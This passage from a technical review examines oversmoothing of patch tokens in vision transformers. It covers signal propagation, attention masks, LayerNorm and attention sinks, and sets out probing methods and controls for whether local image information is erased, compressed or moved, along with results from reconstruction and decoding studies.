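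### Random weights at the start of training

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) found in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that tokens in untrained residual networks do converge with depth unless the updates are scaled down. They assume uniform attention, linear MLPs, and separate random weights with mean zero in each layer. The network multiplies the attention update by $\alpha_1$ and the MLP update by $\alpha_2$ before adding them to the tokens.

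Uniform attention gives every token the same update, so it changes only the mean component. In a space with many channels, a random update is nearly perpendicular to the vector it is added to, so it almost always makes the mean longer. The linear MLPs lengthen both components equally. Combining the paper's formulas for token length and token similarity gives, for the expected squared sizes after $L$ layers,

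$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|D_L\|_F^2}{\mathbb{E}\|M_L\|_F^2} = \frac{1}{(1+\alpha_1^2)^L}\cdot\frac{\|D_0\|_F^2}{\|M_0\|_F^2}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 1$, as in a standard residual connection, each layer multiplies the deviation-to-mean ratio by about 0.71, which leaves 1.6% of its starting value after 12 layers. With $\alpha_1 = 1/\sqrt{L}$, the ratio is still 62% of its starting value after 12 layers and about 61% in the limit of infinite depth. After 12 layers, tokens of equal length that start with a mean cosine of 0.2 would reach about 0.4 with this scaling and 0.999 without it.

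This is consistent with the result that convergence is avoidable, because trained value weights can produce updates that counteract the mean, while random updates have no tendency to do so.

Homogenization at initialization also makes attention harder to train. If all the tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the queries or keys has no effect on the output and their gradients are zero. For random tokens with an average correlation of $\rho$, Noci and colleagues find that the squared gradient for the queries and keys is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$. At $\rho = 0.9$, it is 1% of its value at $\rho = 0$. The squared gradient for the value weights grows with $1 + \rho(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With 196 tokens, that is a 176-fold increase over the same range of $\rho$.

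This could also explain why depth, similarity and poor accuracy occur together, through an effect on training rather than a limit on what the finished network can represent. It also fits the success of LayerScale, which starts deep networks with very small updates. However, the experiments used translation models with Post-LN. In tests at initialization, Pre-LN slowed the rise in similarity even without the scaling, probably because token vectors grow longer with depth while LayerNorm keeps the input to each update at a fixed size, so later updates change the tokens relatively little.

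### Attention masks and LayerNorm

A mask restricts which tokens can attend to which. Wu and colleagues prove that tokens still converge in a network of attention layers alone, provided that at least one token can influence all the others over several layers. Their bound on the deviation component is

$$\|D_t\|_F \le C\,(1-\epsilon^r)^{t/r},$$

where $t$ is the number of layers, $C$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is the smallest attention weight the mask allows, and $r$ is the number of layers that the most central token needs to reach every other. Full attention has $r = 1$. If each patch in a 14 by 14 grid can attend only to itself and its immediate neighbours, including diagonal ones, $r$ is 7.

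A larger $r$ weakens the guarantee, but that alone doesn't show that tokens converge more slowly. In experiments with BERT reduced to its attention layers, more local masks did slow convergence.

A local attention mask slows oversmoothing more for some patterns than for others. If each patch averages its neighbourhood with equal weights, a smooth change from left to right loses only about 2% of its size per layer, while a chessboard pattern shrinks to about a ninth of its size, except near the border. Uniform attention over the whole image would remove both patterns in a single layer.

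LayerNorm does not necessarily prevent convergence, because it subtracts each token's mean over its own channels, not the mean across tokens. Applying LayerNorm without its learned scale and offset to the earlier tokens $(10, 1, 0)$, $(10, 0, 1)$ and $(10, -1, -1)$ raises their mean raw cosine from 0.980 to 0.992. It would remove the shared offset completely only if that offset had the same value in every channel. A learned scale can reduce the shared offset further, for example by shrinking the one channel that holds it.

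Wu and colleagues simplify LayerNorm to rescaling each token to length one. They prove that the tokens still converge to a single point if the input meets mild conditions and the value matrices are orthogonal (they only rotate or reflect vectors). A two-token example shows that other value matrices can prevent this convergence.

Let the first token attend only to itself, and let the second give equal weight to both. The value matrix adds $w$ times the first channel to the second. With $w = 2$, the tokens $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ stay where they are, about 150 degrees apart. For the second token, a layer works as follows:

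1. Averaging with the first token gives $(-0.25, 0.07)$.
2. The value matrix turns this into $(-0.25, -0.43)$, which cancels the pull of the first token.
3. Rescaling to length one restores $(-0.5, -0.87)$.

Without the last step, the second token would be half as long after one layer but the first token's pull would stay the same, so the cancellation would fail in the next layer.

The general theorem states that, with suitable weights, equilibria of every possible rank exist and a sizeable set of inputs never collapses to rank one. It assumes a causal mask, under which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Standard vision transformers don't use this mask, and they include residual connections and MLPs, which the theorem leaves out. In simulations, only a fairly small range of inputs led to the higher-rank equilibria. The theorem therefore shows that LayerNorm can help preserve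 rank, but not that it does so in a given vision model.

### Heads that avoid mixing

A layer can also limit smoothing by mixing the tokens very little. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a head to do this. In an attention sink, tokens give nearly all their weight to one token, usually the first in a text. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. In a diagonal pattern, each token attends to itself, so the head transforms every token separately, as an MLP does.

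They also analyse one attention step with a residual connection as the attention matrix moves gradually from diagonal to uniform. Denser attention can raise or lower the similarity between tokens, depending on the value and output weights. If these weights multiply every channel by $h$ and the residual has strength 1, denser attention raises cosine similarity for $h > 0$ and lowers it for $-1 < h < 0$. The negative case agrees with the result of Dovonon and colleagues for eigenvalues between −1 and 0.

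In four language models (LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B), about half the heads met the condition under which denser attention raises token similarity, and only a few met the opposite condition. In LLaMA3-8B, the value and output weights alone made the tokens less similar on average, but attention raised similarity by more than the weights lowered it. Replacing the trained attention with uniform attention raised similarity considerably further. So value weights that make tokens less similar under dense attention are possible, but uncommon in these models.

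Attention sinks may be more common than diagonal patterns because they require smaller weights. If the tokens are all perpendicular, a sink needs a query–key matrix with only one nonzero singular value, while a diagonal pattern needs one for each token. With 197 tokens, the sum of singular values, which weight decay penalizes, is about 14 times as large for the diagonal pattern. In GPT2-medium, 6% of the heads put at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal, compared with 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B.

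These percentages may not carry over to vision transformers, which have no fixed first word and let every patch attend to every other. The class token or a high-norm token may act as a sink, but its value vector may not be near zero. In that case, the head adds nearly the same vector to every patch, which makes the patch tokens more alike. It would therefore be useful to record each head's share of attention on the diagonal and on any sink, and the length of the vector the sink contributes.

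### Attributing the rise to attention, MLPs or normalization

The most useful place to measure is the residual stream, which is the running sum that carries the tokens from block to block. In each block, save the patch tokens $X$ at the input, $X + U$ after adding the attention update $U$, and $X + U + V$ after adding the MLP update $V$. Compute the deviation-to-mean ratio $r$ at all three points for each image. The contributions are then

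$$\Delta_{\text{attention}} = \log\frac{r(X+U)}{r(X)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{MLP}} = \log\frac{r(X+U+V)}{r(X+U)}.$$

Logarithms make the contributions add up exactly to the total change over all blocks. The sizes of the two components should be recorded too, as this made-up block shows:

| Point in the block | Mean component | Deviation component | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 | 4.0 | 0.40 | – |
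| After attention | 14 | 4.2 | 0.30 | −0.29 |
| After MLP | 14 | 5.6 | 0.40 | +0.29 |

The ratio is the same at the end as at the start, although both parts changed it. Attention lowered the ratio by enlarging the mean, not by shrinking the differences between tokens. Effective rank is also worth measuring at the same three points.

In a Pre-LN block, LayerNorm changes only the copy of the tokens that goes into attention or the MLP, so any diversity it adds doesn't remain in the residual stream. This may affect the layer-by-layer figures from Dovonon and colleagues. In ViT-B, LayerNorm's gain in effective rank almost equals attention's loss, and in ViT-L the gain is 17.7 and the loss is 18.7. We would expect such close matches if attention's output was compared with its normalized input, in which case much of attention's apparent effect is just the loss of LayerNorm's gain. A final LayerNorm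 after the last block does change the output tokens directly, so its contribution can be added to the total.

If attention accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, the next step is to separate the effect of mixing from that of the value weights by replacing every head's attention matrix in one block with the identity matrix, leaving the rest of the block unchanged, and recomputing $r(X+U)$. If the ratio still falls about as much, the value and output weights or their biases are responsible. If the fall disappears, mixing caused it. A second run with uniform attention shows how much smoothing the trained attention pattern avoids.

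If an MLP lowers the ratio, it is probably adding a similar vector to every patch. Subtracting the update's average over all patches and many images, then measuring the ratio again, shows whether that vector is a fixed offset or a summary that differs between images.

These contributions show where the ratio changed, which may not be where the cause lies. Attention in block 5 might write a small shared vector that an MLP in block 9 enlarges, and the calculation would then assign the change to block 9. One can test for this by scaling down the block 5 update, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the later change shrinks. Small reductions, such as 10%, are safest because large ones give the later blocks inputs unlike any they received in training.

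## How to test whether local information is erased or compressed

Similarity scores show that patch tokens have become alike, but not what happened to the content of each patch. Take one local feature, such as whether a patch is bright or dark. In a deep layer, it can have one of four outcomes:

- *Erased*: no decoder can recover it from the patch's token at the precision the network works with.
- *Compressed*: the token still holds it, but in few directions or in directions of small variance.
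- *Present but not linearly decodable*: a non-linear decoder can recover it, but a linear one can't.
- *Moved*: the patch's own token has lost it, but tokens at other positions hold it.

The table gives a made-up token for each outcome. In each token, $s$ is +1 for a bright patch and −1 for a dark one, while $u$ and $v$ are random signs unrelated to brightness. The scores are $R^2$, the share of the variance in $s$ that a decoder predicts on unseen data.

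| Outcome | Token of the patch | Linear decoder | Linear, after whitening | Non-linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | $(10, u, v)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compressed | $(10, u, u + 0.01s)$ | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Not linearly decodable | $(10, u, us)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moved | $(10, u, s_{\text{left}})$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, each token holds the brightness of the patch to its left, so a decoder would find $s$ in the token to the right.

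All four rows have a mean raw cosine of about 0.98 and a deviation-to-mean ratio of about 0.14, so neither measure distinguishes them. The centred effective rank is about 1 in the compressed row and 2 in the others. But the compressed row's rank would also be 1 if the $0.01s$ were missing, so effective rank can't distinguish compression from loss.

### Why "erased" needs a precision, a noise level and a class of decoder

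A block computes its output from its input tokens alone, so it can't create information about the image. If $Y$ is an attribute of the image and $Z_\ell$ stands for all the tokens after block $\ell$, including the class token, the data-processing inequality states that

$$I(Y; Z_{\ell+1}) \le I(Y; Z_\ell),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Content that has vanished from every token at block 6 can't return at block 9. A single token can regain content, however, because attention may bring it back from another position.

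The inequality permits information loss but doesn't imply it. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions loses no information in exact arithmetic, because it can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a related result that allows GELU, which isn't strictly increasing. In a language model with a causal mask, two different texts almost surely produce different final-token states. The distance between the two states is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. Some weights give the two texts different states, so random initial weights almost surely do too, and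 gradient descent preserves this. The proof doesn't cover vision transformers, but a similar result seems likely, since 8-bit images are also a finite set of inputs. In exact arithmetic, one deep patch token might then identify the whole image, so almost no local information would count as erased.

Networks compute with rounded numbers, though. The bfloat16 format keeps eight significant binary digits, so its values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If a coordinate is 10.01 for a bright patch and 9.99 for a dark one, both values round to 10, and subtracting the mean afterwards doesn't recover the difference. On a coordinate centered at zero, the corresponding values of 0.01 and −0.01 are stored with a rounding error of at most 0.3%.

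Rounding can also erase small updates one at a time. If a network stores its residual stream in bfloat16, adding 0.01 to a coordinate at 10 twelve times leaves it at 10, although the updates add up to almost two rounding steps. Some trace of a difference can remain if it appears in many coordinates. If their values before rounding are spread evenly between rounding points, adding 0.01 still moves about one in six of them to the next step.

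In language models, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports finding no two prompts with the same final-token state, either at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced some matches, mostly in deeper layers. Two prompts can have different states even if most of their details are gone, so the lack of exact matches is weak evidence that any particular feature survives. Comparing images that differ in only one patch would be more informative.

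A feature can also survive rounding but be too faint to matter, so Goldfeld and colleagues add random noise to every unit. Their small digit classifier made about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 errors at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. These levels are specific to their network. For another network, the test is to find the largest noise that leaves the model's accuracy unchanged and measure what a decoder can recover at that level. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01 along its direction, noise with the same standard deviation limits a linear decoder's $R^2$ to 0.5, and noise with ten times that standard deviation limits it to about 0.01.

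Homogenization is easy to mistake for information loss when measured too coarsely. Earlier studies grouped activations into bins and reported that networks lose information during training. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that this apparent loss depended on the bin size and reflected inputs of the same class clustering together.

The result also depends on the decoder. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a class of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can use as

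$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

The two terms are the lowest expected prediction losses the class can achieve without and with the token $Z$. If the predictors are unrestricted, the difference between the terms is ordinary mutual information. If the predictors are linear with a fixed error variance, the difference is $R^2$ times the total variance of $Y$.

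Processing can increase usable information. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but a language classifier can use it only after decryption. A linear decoder's score can therefore rise or fall with depth even when the amount of information stays the same.

### The decoding test

1. Choose an attribute and compute it from the pixels of each patch. Weng and colleagues use average colour, colour histograms, edge orientation, energy at different spatial frequencies, local texture patterns, and the 64 leading components of the raw pixels. The attributes need separate scores because a token may keep colour and lose texture.
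2. Split the data by image. If patches from one photo appear on both sides, a decoder can recognize the photo from the shared part of its tokens and recall its colours. Weng and colleagues use 10,000 images on each side, which gives 1.96 million patches per side.
3. Train a linear decoder at the patch embedding and at every later layer, and compute $R^2$ on the unseen images.
4. Whiten the tokens and train the decoder again. Whitening rotates and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance.
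5. Train a non-linear decoder, such as a network with one or two hidden layers.
6. Remove the directions of largest variance and train again.
7. Try to decode the same patch from other tokens.

Testing starts with the patch embedding because it can lose detail before any attention takes place. *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026) points out that an embedding with fewer entries than the patch has pixel values maps many patches to the same vector. ViT-B/16 has enough entries to avoid this, but a model with 384 entries and the same patch size discards at least half the directions in which patches can vary. If a detail is already missing from the embedding, oversmoothing did not remove it.

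Whitening matters because most linear decoders penalize large weights. With a ridge penalty $\lambda$, the decoder multiplies the signal along a direction of variance $\sigma^2$ by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. Weng and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.001$, which keeps half of a signal in a direction of variance 0.001 and only 1% at variance 0.00001. They also scale each channel to a variance of one, but this doesn't help if the low-variance direction is a mixture of channels. In the compressed row of the table, the last two channels each have a variance of about one, but brightness lies in their tiny difference, so the score is 0.09 without whitening and 1 with it.

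Without a penalty, whitening wouldn't change the best linear decoder's score. If whitening raises the score, the information was already linearly decodable, but the penalty or an optimizer that stopped early had kept the decoder from using it. Whitening also amplifies rounding error and noise in the low-variance directions. It is safest to compute the scaling from the training images only and to test the result at the chosen noise level.

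If a non-linear decoder fails to recover local information, that is weak evidence of erasure, because the decoder may have trained badly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear decoders with one-hidden-layer networks in small sequence models. The network did better in one case (0.852 against 0.804) and worse in another (0.525 against 0.560), although it should be able to do almost anything a linear decoder can. Planting an artificial feature in the tokens, at smaller and smaller sizes, shows how faint a signal the decoder can detect.

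To find which directions carry the attribute, one can compute the principal components of the training tokens, remove the top 1, 10 or 100, and retrain the decoder each time. If the score barely changes after removing the components that hold 90% of the variance, the remaining low-variance directions are enough to decode the attribute. The reverse test keeps only the top components. If the decoder reaches its full score with only three, the signal fits into a few directions.

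Content that has moved is harder to find because attention can send it to different positions in different images. A decoder with fixed weights for each position would miss it, so a decoder with its own attention layer is better. Another test is to change the pixels of a single patch, run both versions of the image through the model, and see which tokens differ. This shows which tokens the patch influences, but only decoding can show whether its content is recoverable from them. High-norm tokens again need separate scores, as in the experiments of Baxevanakis and colleagues.

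### Controls

The untrained network used as a baseline for similarity is also a useful baseline for decoding. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a linear decoder to label parts of speech from the language model ELMo. The decoder reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer, but also 96.3% when an untrained network replaced the trained layers, so the high score alone was not evidence that training had produced the information. For patch tokens, a low score is often more interesting. If colour is hard to decode from the trained network's last block but just as hard to decode from the untrained network's, the training loss probably isn't responsible.

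If the attribute values are shuffled across all patches, $R^2$ on unseen images should be about zero. A clearly positive score means that information has leaked between the training and test sets.

For their control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, which a decoder can learn only by recognizing the word. A linear decoder reached 71.2% accuracy on these labels and 97.2% on the real part-of-speech labels. A decoder with one hidden layer reached 92.8% on the random labels and 97.3% on the real ones. The gap between the two accuracies, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear decoder and only 4.5 for the non-linear one. The non-linear decoder's high accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. An equivalent test for images could sort patches into 1,000 types by their pixels and give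 each type a random label.

Low selectivity does not matter when testing whether content has been erased. If a decoder recovers a patch type's random label on unseen images, the token must still contain enough information to identify the type. Low selectivity only weakens the claim that the network represents the attribute explicitly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports this reading. Its control accuracy fell substantially when the tokens came from a random model, so the control score depends on what the tokens contain as well as on the decoder's power.

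Position alone can predict a patch's attribute, since the top of a photo is often bright sky. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. For images, this means swapping attribute values between photos while keeping each value at its place in the grid. Any score that remains after the shuffle comes from position.

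Neighbouring patches are the most important control for homogenized tokens. A token that has lost the information about its own patch can still predict the patch's colour quite well if it holds the average of its surroundings. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the quantity to measure, which is the usable information in a token beyond what another variable provides, in this case the neighbours' pixels. With linear decoders, it corresponds to the gain in $R^2$ when the token is added as a predictor alongside those pixels.

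Suppose a decoder can predict a patch with an $R^2$ of 0.80 from either its neighbours alone or its token alone. If using both raises the $R^2$ to only 0.81, the token adds almost no information about the patch beyond what the neighbours provide. If it rises to 0.95, the token explains three quarters of the variance the neighbours left unexplained. A simple decoder may underestimate how well the surroundings predict the patch, so a masked autoencoder is a stronger baseline.

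### Present is not the same as used

Successful decoding shows that information is present in a token, but the model may never use it. For example, the original vision transformer's classifier ignores the final patch tokens. The information may also be in the wrong form for a given task. Weng and colleagues note that a token can encode a patch's texture without making it possible to match that patch across views.

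To test whether later blocks use an attribute, one can remove the directions that carry it at block 8, run the remaining blocks, and measure the change in the output. Removing a single direction isn't enough, because others may carry the same attribute, and *Refit the Probe* argues that this kind of ablation is not a test of necessity. Before interpreting the change in output, one should check that a newly trained decoder can't recover the attribute from the edited tokens. Removing random directions with the same total variance shows how much of the change comes from general damage to the tokens.

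An intervention can also test how much detail the blocks can pass on. In *UniSpace*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied SigLIP2, an image encoder trained to match images with text. They replaced its patch embedding with a random one, froze all the blocks, and trained identical decoders to reconstruct the pixels. With the random embedding, reconstruction quality at the last layer rose from 20.96 to 24.66 decibels, so the squared error fell by more than half. The same blocks can therefore pass on more detail than they do in the original model, which decoding that model alone could not have shown.

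Quality right after the patch embedding was almost the same for both versions, at 39.29 and 39.68 decibels, so the original embedding had not discarded the detail. The difference arose later, in how the blocks processed the embedding's output. This conflicts with Yan and colleagues' conclusion that the patch embedding is the bottleneck. The random embedding also gave the blocks inputs unlike any from training, which may have disrupted their usual attention patterns, and Yan and colleagues note that it destroys the model's semantic representation.

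## What tests of deep patch tokens have found

In most of the models tested, a decoder can still recover an image's broad colours and layout from the last layer, but fine pixel detail is much harder to recover there than at the input. None of the studies ran every test needed to tell the four outcomes apart, so each study rules out some outcomes but leaves more than one possible.

### Colour, edges and texture with and without a patch loss

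Weng and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using their four sizes of vision transformer trained with DINO alone or with DINO and iBOT. Their score, Local Appearance Decodability, is the $R^2$ of a linear decoder that predicts 122 numbers about a patch from its token. The numbers fall into six groups:

| Group | Numbers | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 3 | Mean red, green and blue values |
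| Colour histogram | 24 | Share of pixels in each of eight intensity ranges, per colour channel |
| Edge orientation | 9 | Share of edge strength in each of nine directions |
| Frequency energy | 6 | Strength of brightness changes in six bands, from slow to rapid |
| Texture | 16 | Histogram of codes for which of a pixel's eight neighbours are at least as bright |
| Raw pixels | 64 | The patch's coordinates along the 64 main directions in which patches vary |

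Each number has its own $R^2$, and a group's score is the unweighted average of these values. The equal weighting matters most for the raw pixels, where the first component is usually close to overall brightness and accounts for much of the variance. A token that encoded this component perfectly and the other 63 not at all would score only 0.016.

The decoders took input from four evenly spaced blocks of each model, from a quarter of the way through to the last. In ViT-S and ViT-B, adding iBOT changed the scores little at any depth, though it made average colour and edge orientation easier to decode from the last block. In ViT-L and ViT-H, it brought small gains in some earlier blocks but lowered all six scores at the last one. Edge orientation and texture scores fell most in ViT-H. An earlier block is therefore worth trying first when colour or texture is needed from a large model trained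 this way.

Because appearance stayed decodable in the two smaller models, erasure is unlikely to explain the lower effective rank that came with iBOT.

The drop in the larger models is harder to interpret. Compression alone could lower the scores, because the decoder was trained with a penalty on large weights. The content could also have taken a non-linear form or moved to another token. The decoder saw only the patch's own token, and each of the eight models also had four registers, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no patch. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score doesn't establish that the information is gone.

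It is also uncertain whether model size caused the difference. The two larger models skipped blocks more often during training, ViT-H used half the batch size, and each configuration was trained only once.

Weng and colleagues ran the same decoder on MAE and SimMIM, two ViT-B models trained to reconstruct masked pixels. Both scored high for average colour and raw pixels in their deep layers, so a deep patch token can keep its patch's appearance in a form that a linear decoder can use. The size of the gap between these models and the DINO models can't be attributed to the loss alone, because their training budgets also differed.

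### Appearance and matching come apart

A second test measures whether matching patch tokens can locate a crop within its original image. Weng and colleagues took 628 crops from 157 images, each covering about 10% of its image, and enlarged them to the full input size. For each patch token of the crop, they found the token in the whole image with the highest raw cosine similarity. A match counts as correct if it falls inside the area the crop came from, so random matching would succeed about 10% of the time.

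The next table shows how adding iBOT changed the results. Effective rank is a percentage of its maximum, and the other values are changes in percentage points.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance scores, last block | similar | similar | all six lower | all six lower |
| Patch matching, last block | −11.8 | −16.9 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| Object tracking in video | −0.8 | −6.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
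| Segmentation | +2.9 | +2.3 | +7.7 | +9.1 |
| Effective rank | 69.1 → 62.9 | 70.6 → 62.4 | 66.4 → 58.8 | 63.9 → 54.6 |

Matching accuracy in ViT-B fell from about 42% to 25%, even though colour and texture could still be decoded. Compression could explain this, because a linear decoder can amplify small differences that barely affect raw cosine similarity. If so, subtracting each image's mean token or whitening the tokens should restore much of the lost accuracy. This check would take little compute and could be run on any model whose similarity maps look blurred.

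In the larger models, matching improved as appearance became harder to decode. Enlarging the crop makes its sides about three times as long, so its patches show different fine texture from the patches they should match. A token that holds less information about texture and more about the object may match better.

Segmentation improved most in the two models whose final tokens lost decodable information about appearance. But the segmentation model also used tokens from three earlier parts of the network, which could supply detail that the last block no longer provided. The result therefore doesn't show that the final tokens alone were better for segmentation. Segmentation labels also ignore colour and texture differences within an object, so a model can score well without encoding them.

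### Rebuilding pixels from the last layer

Reconstruction tests measure how much of the whole image a decoder can recover, usually scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). Each 10 dB increase cuts the squared error to a tenth, and 20 dB corresponds to a typical error of 10% of the pixel range.

Yan and colleagues found that pixel recovery in SigLIP2 fell with depth while classification accuracy rose from 0.93% to 81.29%. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar loss in ViT-B/16 and DeiT III. Its decoder was a transformer of the same design as the encoder, followed by a small convolutional network, so it was non-linear and could combine all the tokens.

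| Model | After patch embedding (dB) | After last block (dB) | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, original embedding | 39.29 | 20.96 | 68-fold |
| SigLIP2, random embedding | 39.68 | 24.66 | 32-fold |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.3 | 22.2 | 41-fold |
| DeiT III, Base | 40.4 | 24.0 | 44-fold |

The decoders differ between the two studies, so the SigLIP2 rows aren't directly comparable with the others.

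The frozen SigLIP2 blocks can pass on more detail than they do in the original model, but they still lose a lot of detail with the random embedding.

The experiment can't show that the original tokens contain the extra detail, because the same weights can erase detail from one embedding and preserve it from another. For example, a block might cancel everything along one direction. If the original embedding puts fine texture along that direction, the block erases it. A random embedding would spread the texture over many directions, so most of it would pass through.

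More detail may survive with the random embedding simply because the blocks change its tokens less. LayerNorm fixes the size of the input to each update, so if the random embedding produces longer tokens, each update changes them proportionally less. Comparing the ratio of update length to token length under both embeddings would test this.

The 20.96 dB for the original tokens is only a lower limit on what they contain, so it doesn't show that detail was erased. Yan and colleagues train a second patch embedding that feeds the same frozen blocks, then add a compressed version of its output to the original tokens. They report high-fidelity reconstruction from the combination, so recovering detail doesn't require retraining the blocks.

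Rathjens and colleagues used decoders with as many transformer blocks as the encoder, and error still increased roughly 40-fold, which makes a purely linear explanation of the loss less likely. But many of the decoders were still improving slightly after long training, so their scores are lower limits too.

Many objects remained recognizable in the decoder's reconstructions. ViT-B/16 correctly classified 84% of the images reconstructed from its patch embedding and 60% of those reconstructed from its last block. For DeiT III, the figures were 82% and 67%.

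A reconstruction can look convincing because the decoder has learned what images usually contain. Rathjens and colleagues tested this by recolouring objects, for example turning a stop sign green. A decoder guessing from typical images would make the sign red. They found that broad colour survives in ViT-B/16. The reconstructions kept the unusual colours, and the average difference between reconstructions of differently coloured versions of an image stayed almost constant from the patch embedding to the last block.

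Krishna Kumar measured high raw cosine similarity between patch tokens in the last block of a standard ViT-B. The colour result fits the view that tokens can be very similar and still contain recoverable content, though the two studies may have used different trained versions of the model.

### Whether the content stays in its own token

A decoder that sees all the tokens can recover a patch's colours from whichever tokens hold them, so its output doesn't show whether the content stayed in place or moved. To address this, Rathjens and colleagues replaced a random 20% of the tokens with noise, once at the encoder's output and once at the patch embedding, before the first block.

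In both cases, the noise appeared in the corresponding patches of the reconstruction and had not visibly spread to the others after twelve blocks of attention. This is good evidence that the final tokens of ViT-B/16 remain tied to their own patches, although other tokens may have held copies of the missing content that the decoder didn't use. The decoder never had to fill gaps during training, so it didn't need to learn to use such copies.

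The result was quite different for DETR, an object detector that runs a transformer on the output of a convolutional network. Its decoder filled the damaged places with plausible content, even when the noise entered at the encoder's output. With a more local decoder, which rebuilt each patch from one token, the damage was visible but blended into its surroundings. Several tokens in DETR evidently contained information about the same location.

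Rathjens and colleagues tested how much ViT-B/16 relies on exchange between patches by removing attention among the patch tokens and letting only the class token gather information. After fine-tuning, the model still reached about 69% accuracy on ImageNet. Because fine-tuning let the model adapt to the change, this result doesn't measure how the original model works, but it shows that image classification needs less mixing between patches than the architecture allows.

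Some image-wide information may be easier to find outside the patch tokens. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained decoders on frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders, using either the patch tokens alone or the patch tokens and four register tokens. On ImageNet, adding the registers raised reconstruction quality by 0.24 dB for both encoders, from 19.49 to 19.73 dB for DINOv2 and from 20.30 to 20.54 dB for DINOv3.

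On a smaller set of ImageNet classes, the reduction was 8.5%. More accurate average colour for the image accounted for 43% of the improvement, and more accurate differences between locations accounted for the rest. With the registers, errors in these differences still rose in about 22% of the comparisons.

Drexlin and colleagues also trained linear decoders to predict an image's appearance from DINOv2. Adding the registers to the average patch token raised the $R^2$ for mean colour from 0.735 to 0.820. When the decoder received every patch token separately, adding the registers raised it from 0.573 to 0.663. For a small thumbnail of the image, which depends more on where colours appear, the $R^2$ rose only from 0.241 to 0.247. Random vectors and registers from the wrong image gave no average improvement for either target, so the extra inputs alone don't explain the gains.

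These scores don't show that the patch tokens have lost colour information. The average token is a linear function of all the patch tokens, so an ideal linear decoder would do at least as well with the full set as with the average. The full set scored lower, 0.573 against 0.735, probably because a decoder with so many inputs is harder to fit. Part of the benefit from the registers may likewise come from their holding image-wide colour in a form that is easier to decode.

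Swapping the registers shows that the image decoder uses them. When Drexlin and colleagues kept the patch tokens fixed and inserted registers from a recoloured version of the same image, the reconstruction's average colour moved toward that version's. A decoder that received only the registers recovered some colour and texture but lost much of the objects and layout. The registers thus hold a summary of the scene's appearance, but show little sign of storing the missing detail of individual patches.

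### High-norm tokens

High-norm tokens are the best-documented case of patch tokens that lose local content. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied these tokens in the 40-layer DINOv2-g, where they made up 2.37% of all tokens and began to stand out at about layer 15.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict a token's grid position and the pixels of its patch. Position accuracy was 41.7% for normal tokens and 22.8% for high-norm tokens. Reconstruction error was 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens, even though these tend to come from plain patches, which should be easier to reconstruct.

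The high-norm tokens held much more information about the whole image. A classifier given one randomly chosen normal token identified the aircraft model in 17.1% of images from an aircraft dataset, compared with 79.1% when given a high-norm token and 87.3% when given the class token.

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated these tests on more models. In the table, the first number in each cell is for normal tokens and the second is for the longest 2%.

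| Model | Exact position (%) | Reconstruction error | Image class from one token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |

The reconstruction errors differ greatly from those of Darcet and colleagues, apparently because one study reports the length of the error vector and the other its square. With that adjustment, the results for normal tokens in the largest DINOv2 agree almost exactly, since 18.38 squared is about 338.

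DINOv2-S is a useful control because it has no separate group of high-norm tokens. The 2% of its tokens with the highest norms have 1.36 times the reconstruction error of the rest. In DINOv2-G, the ratio is 2.7, so most of that gap can't be an effect of picking the tokens with the highest norms.

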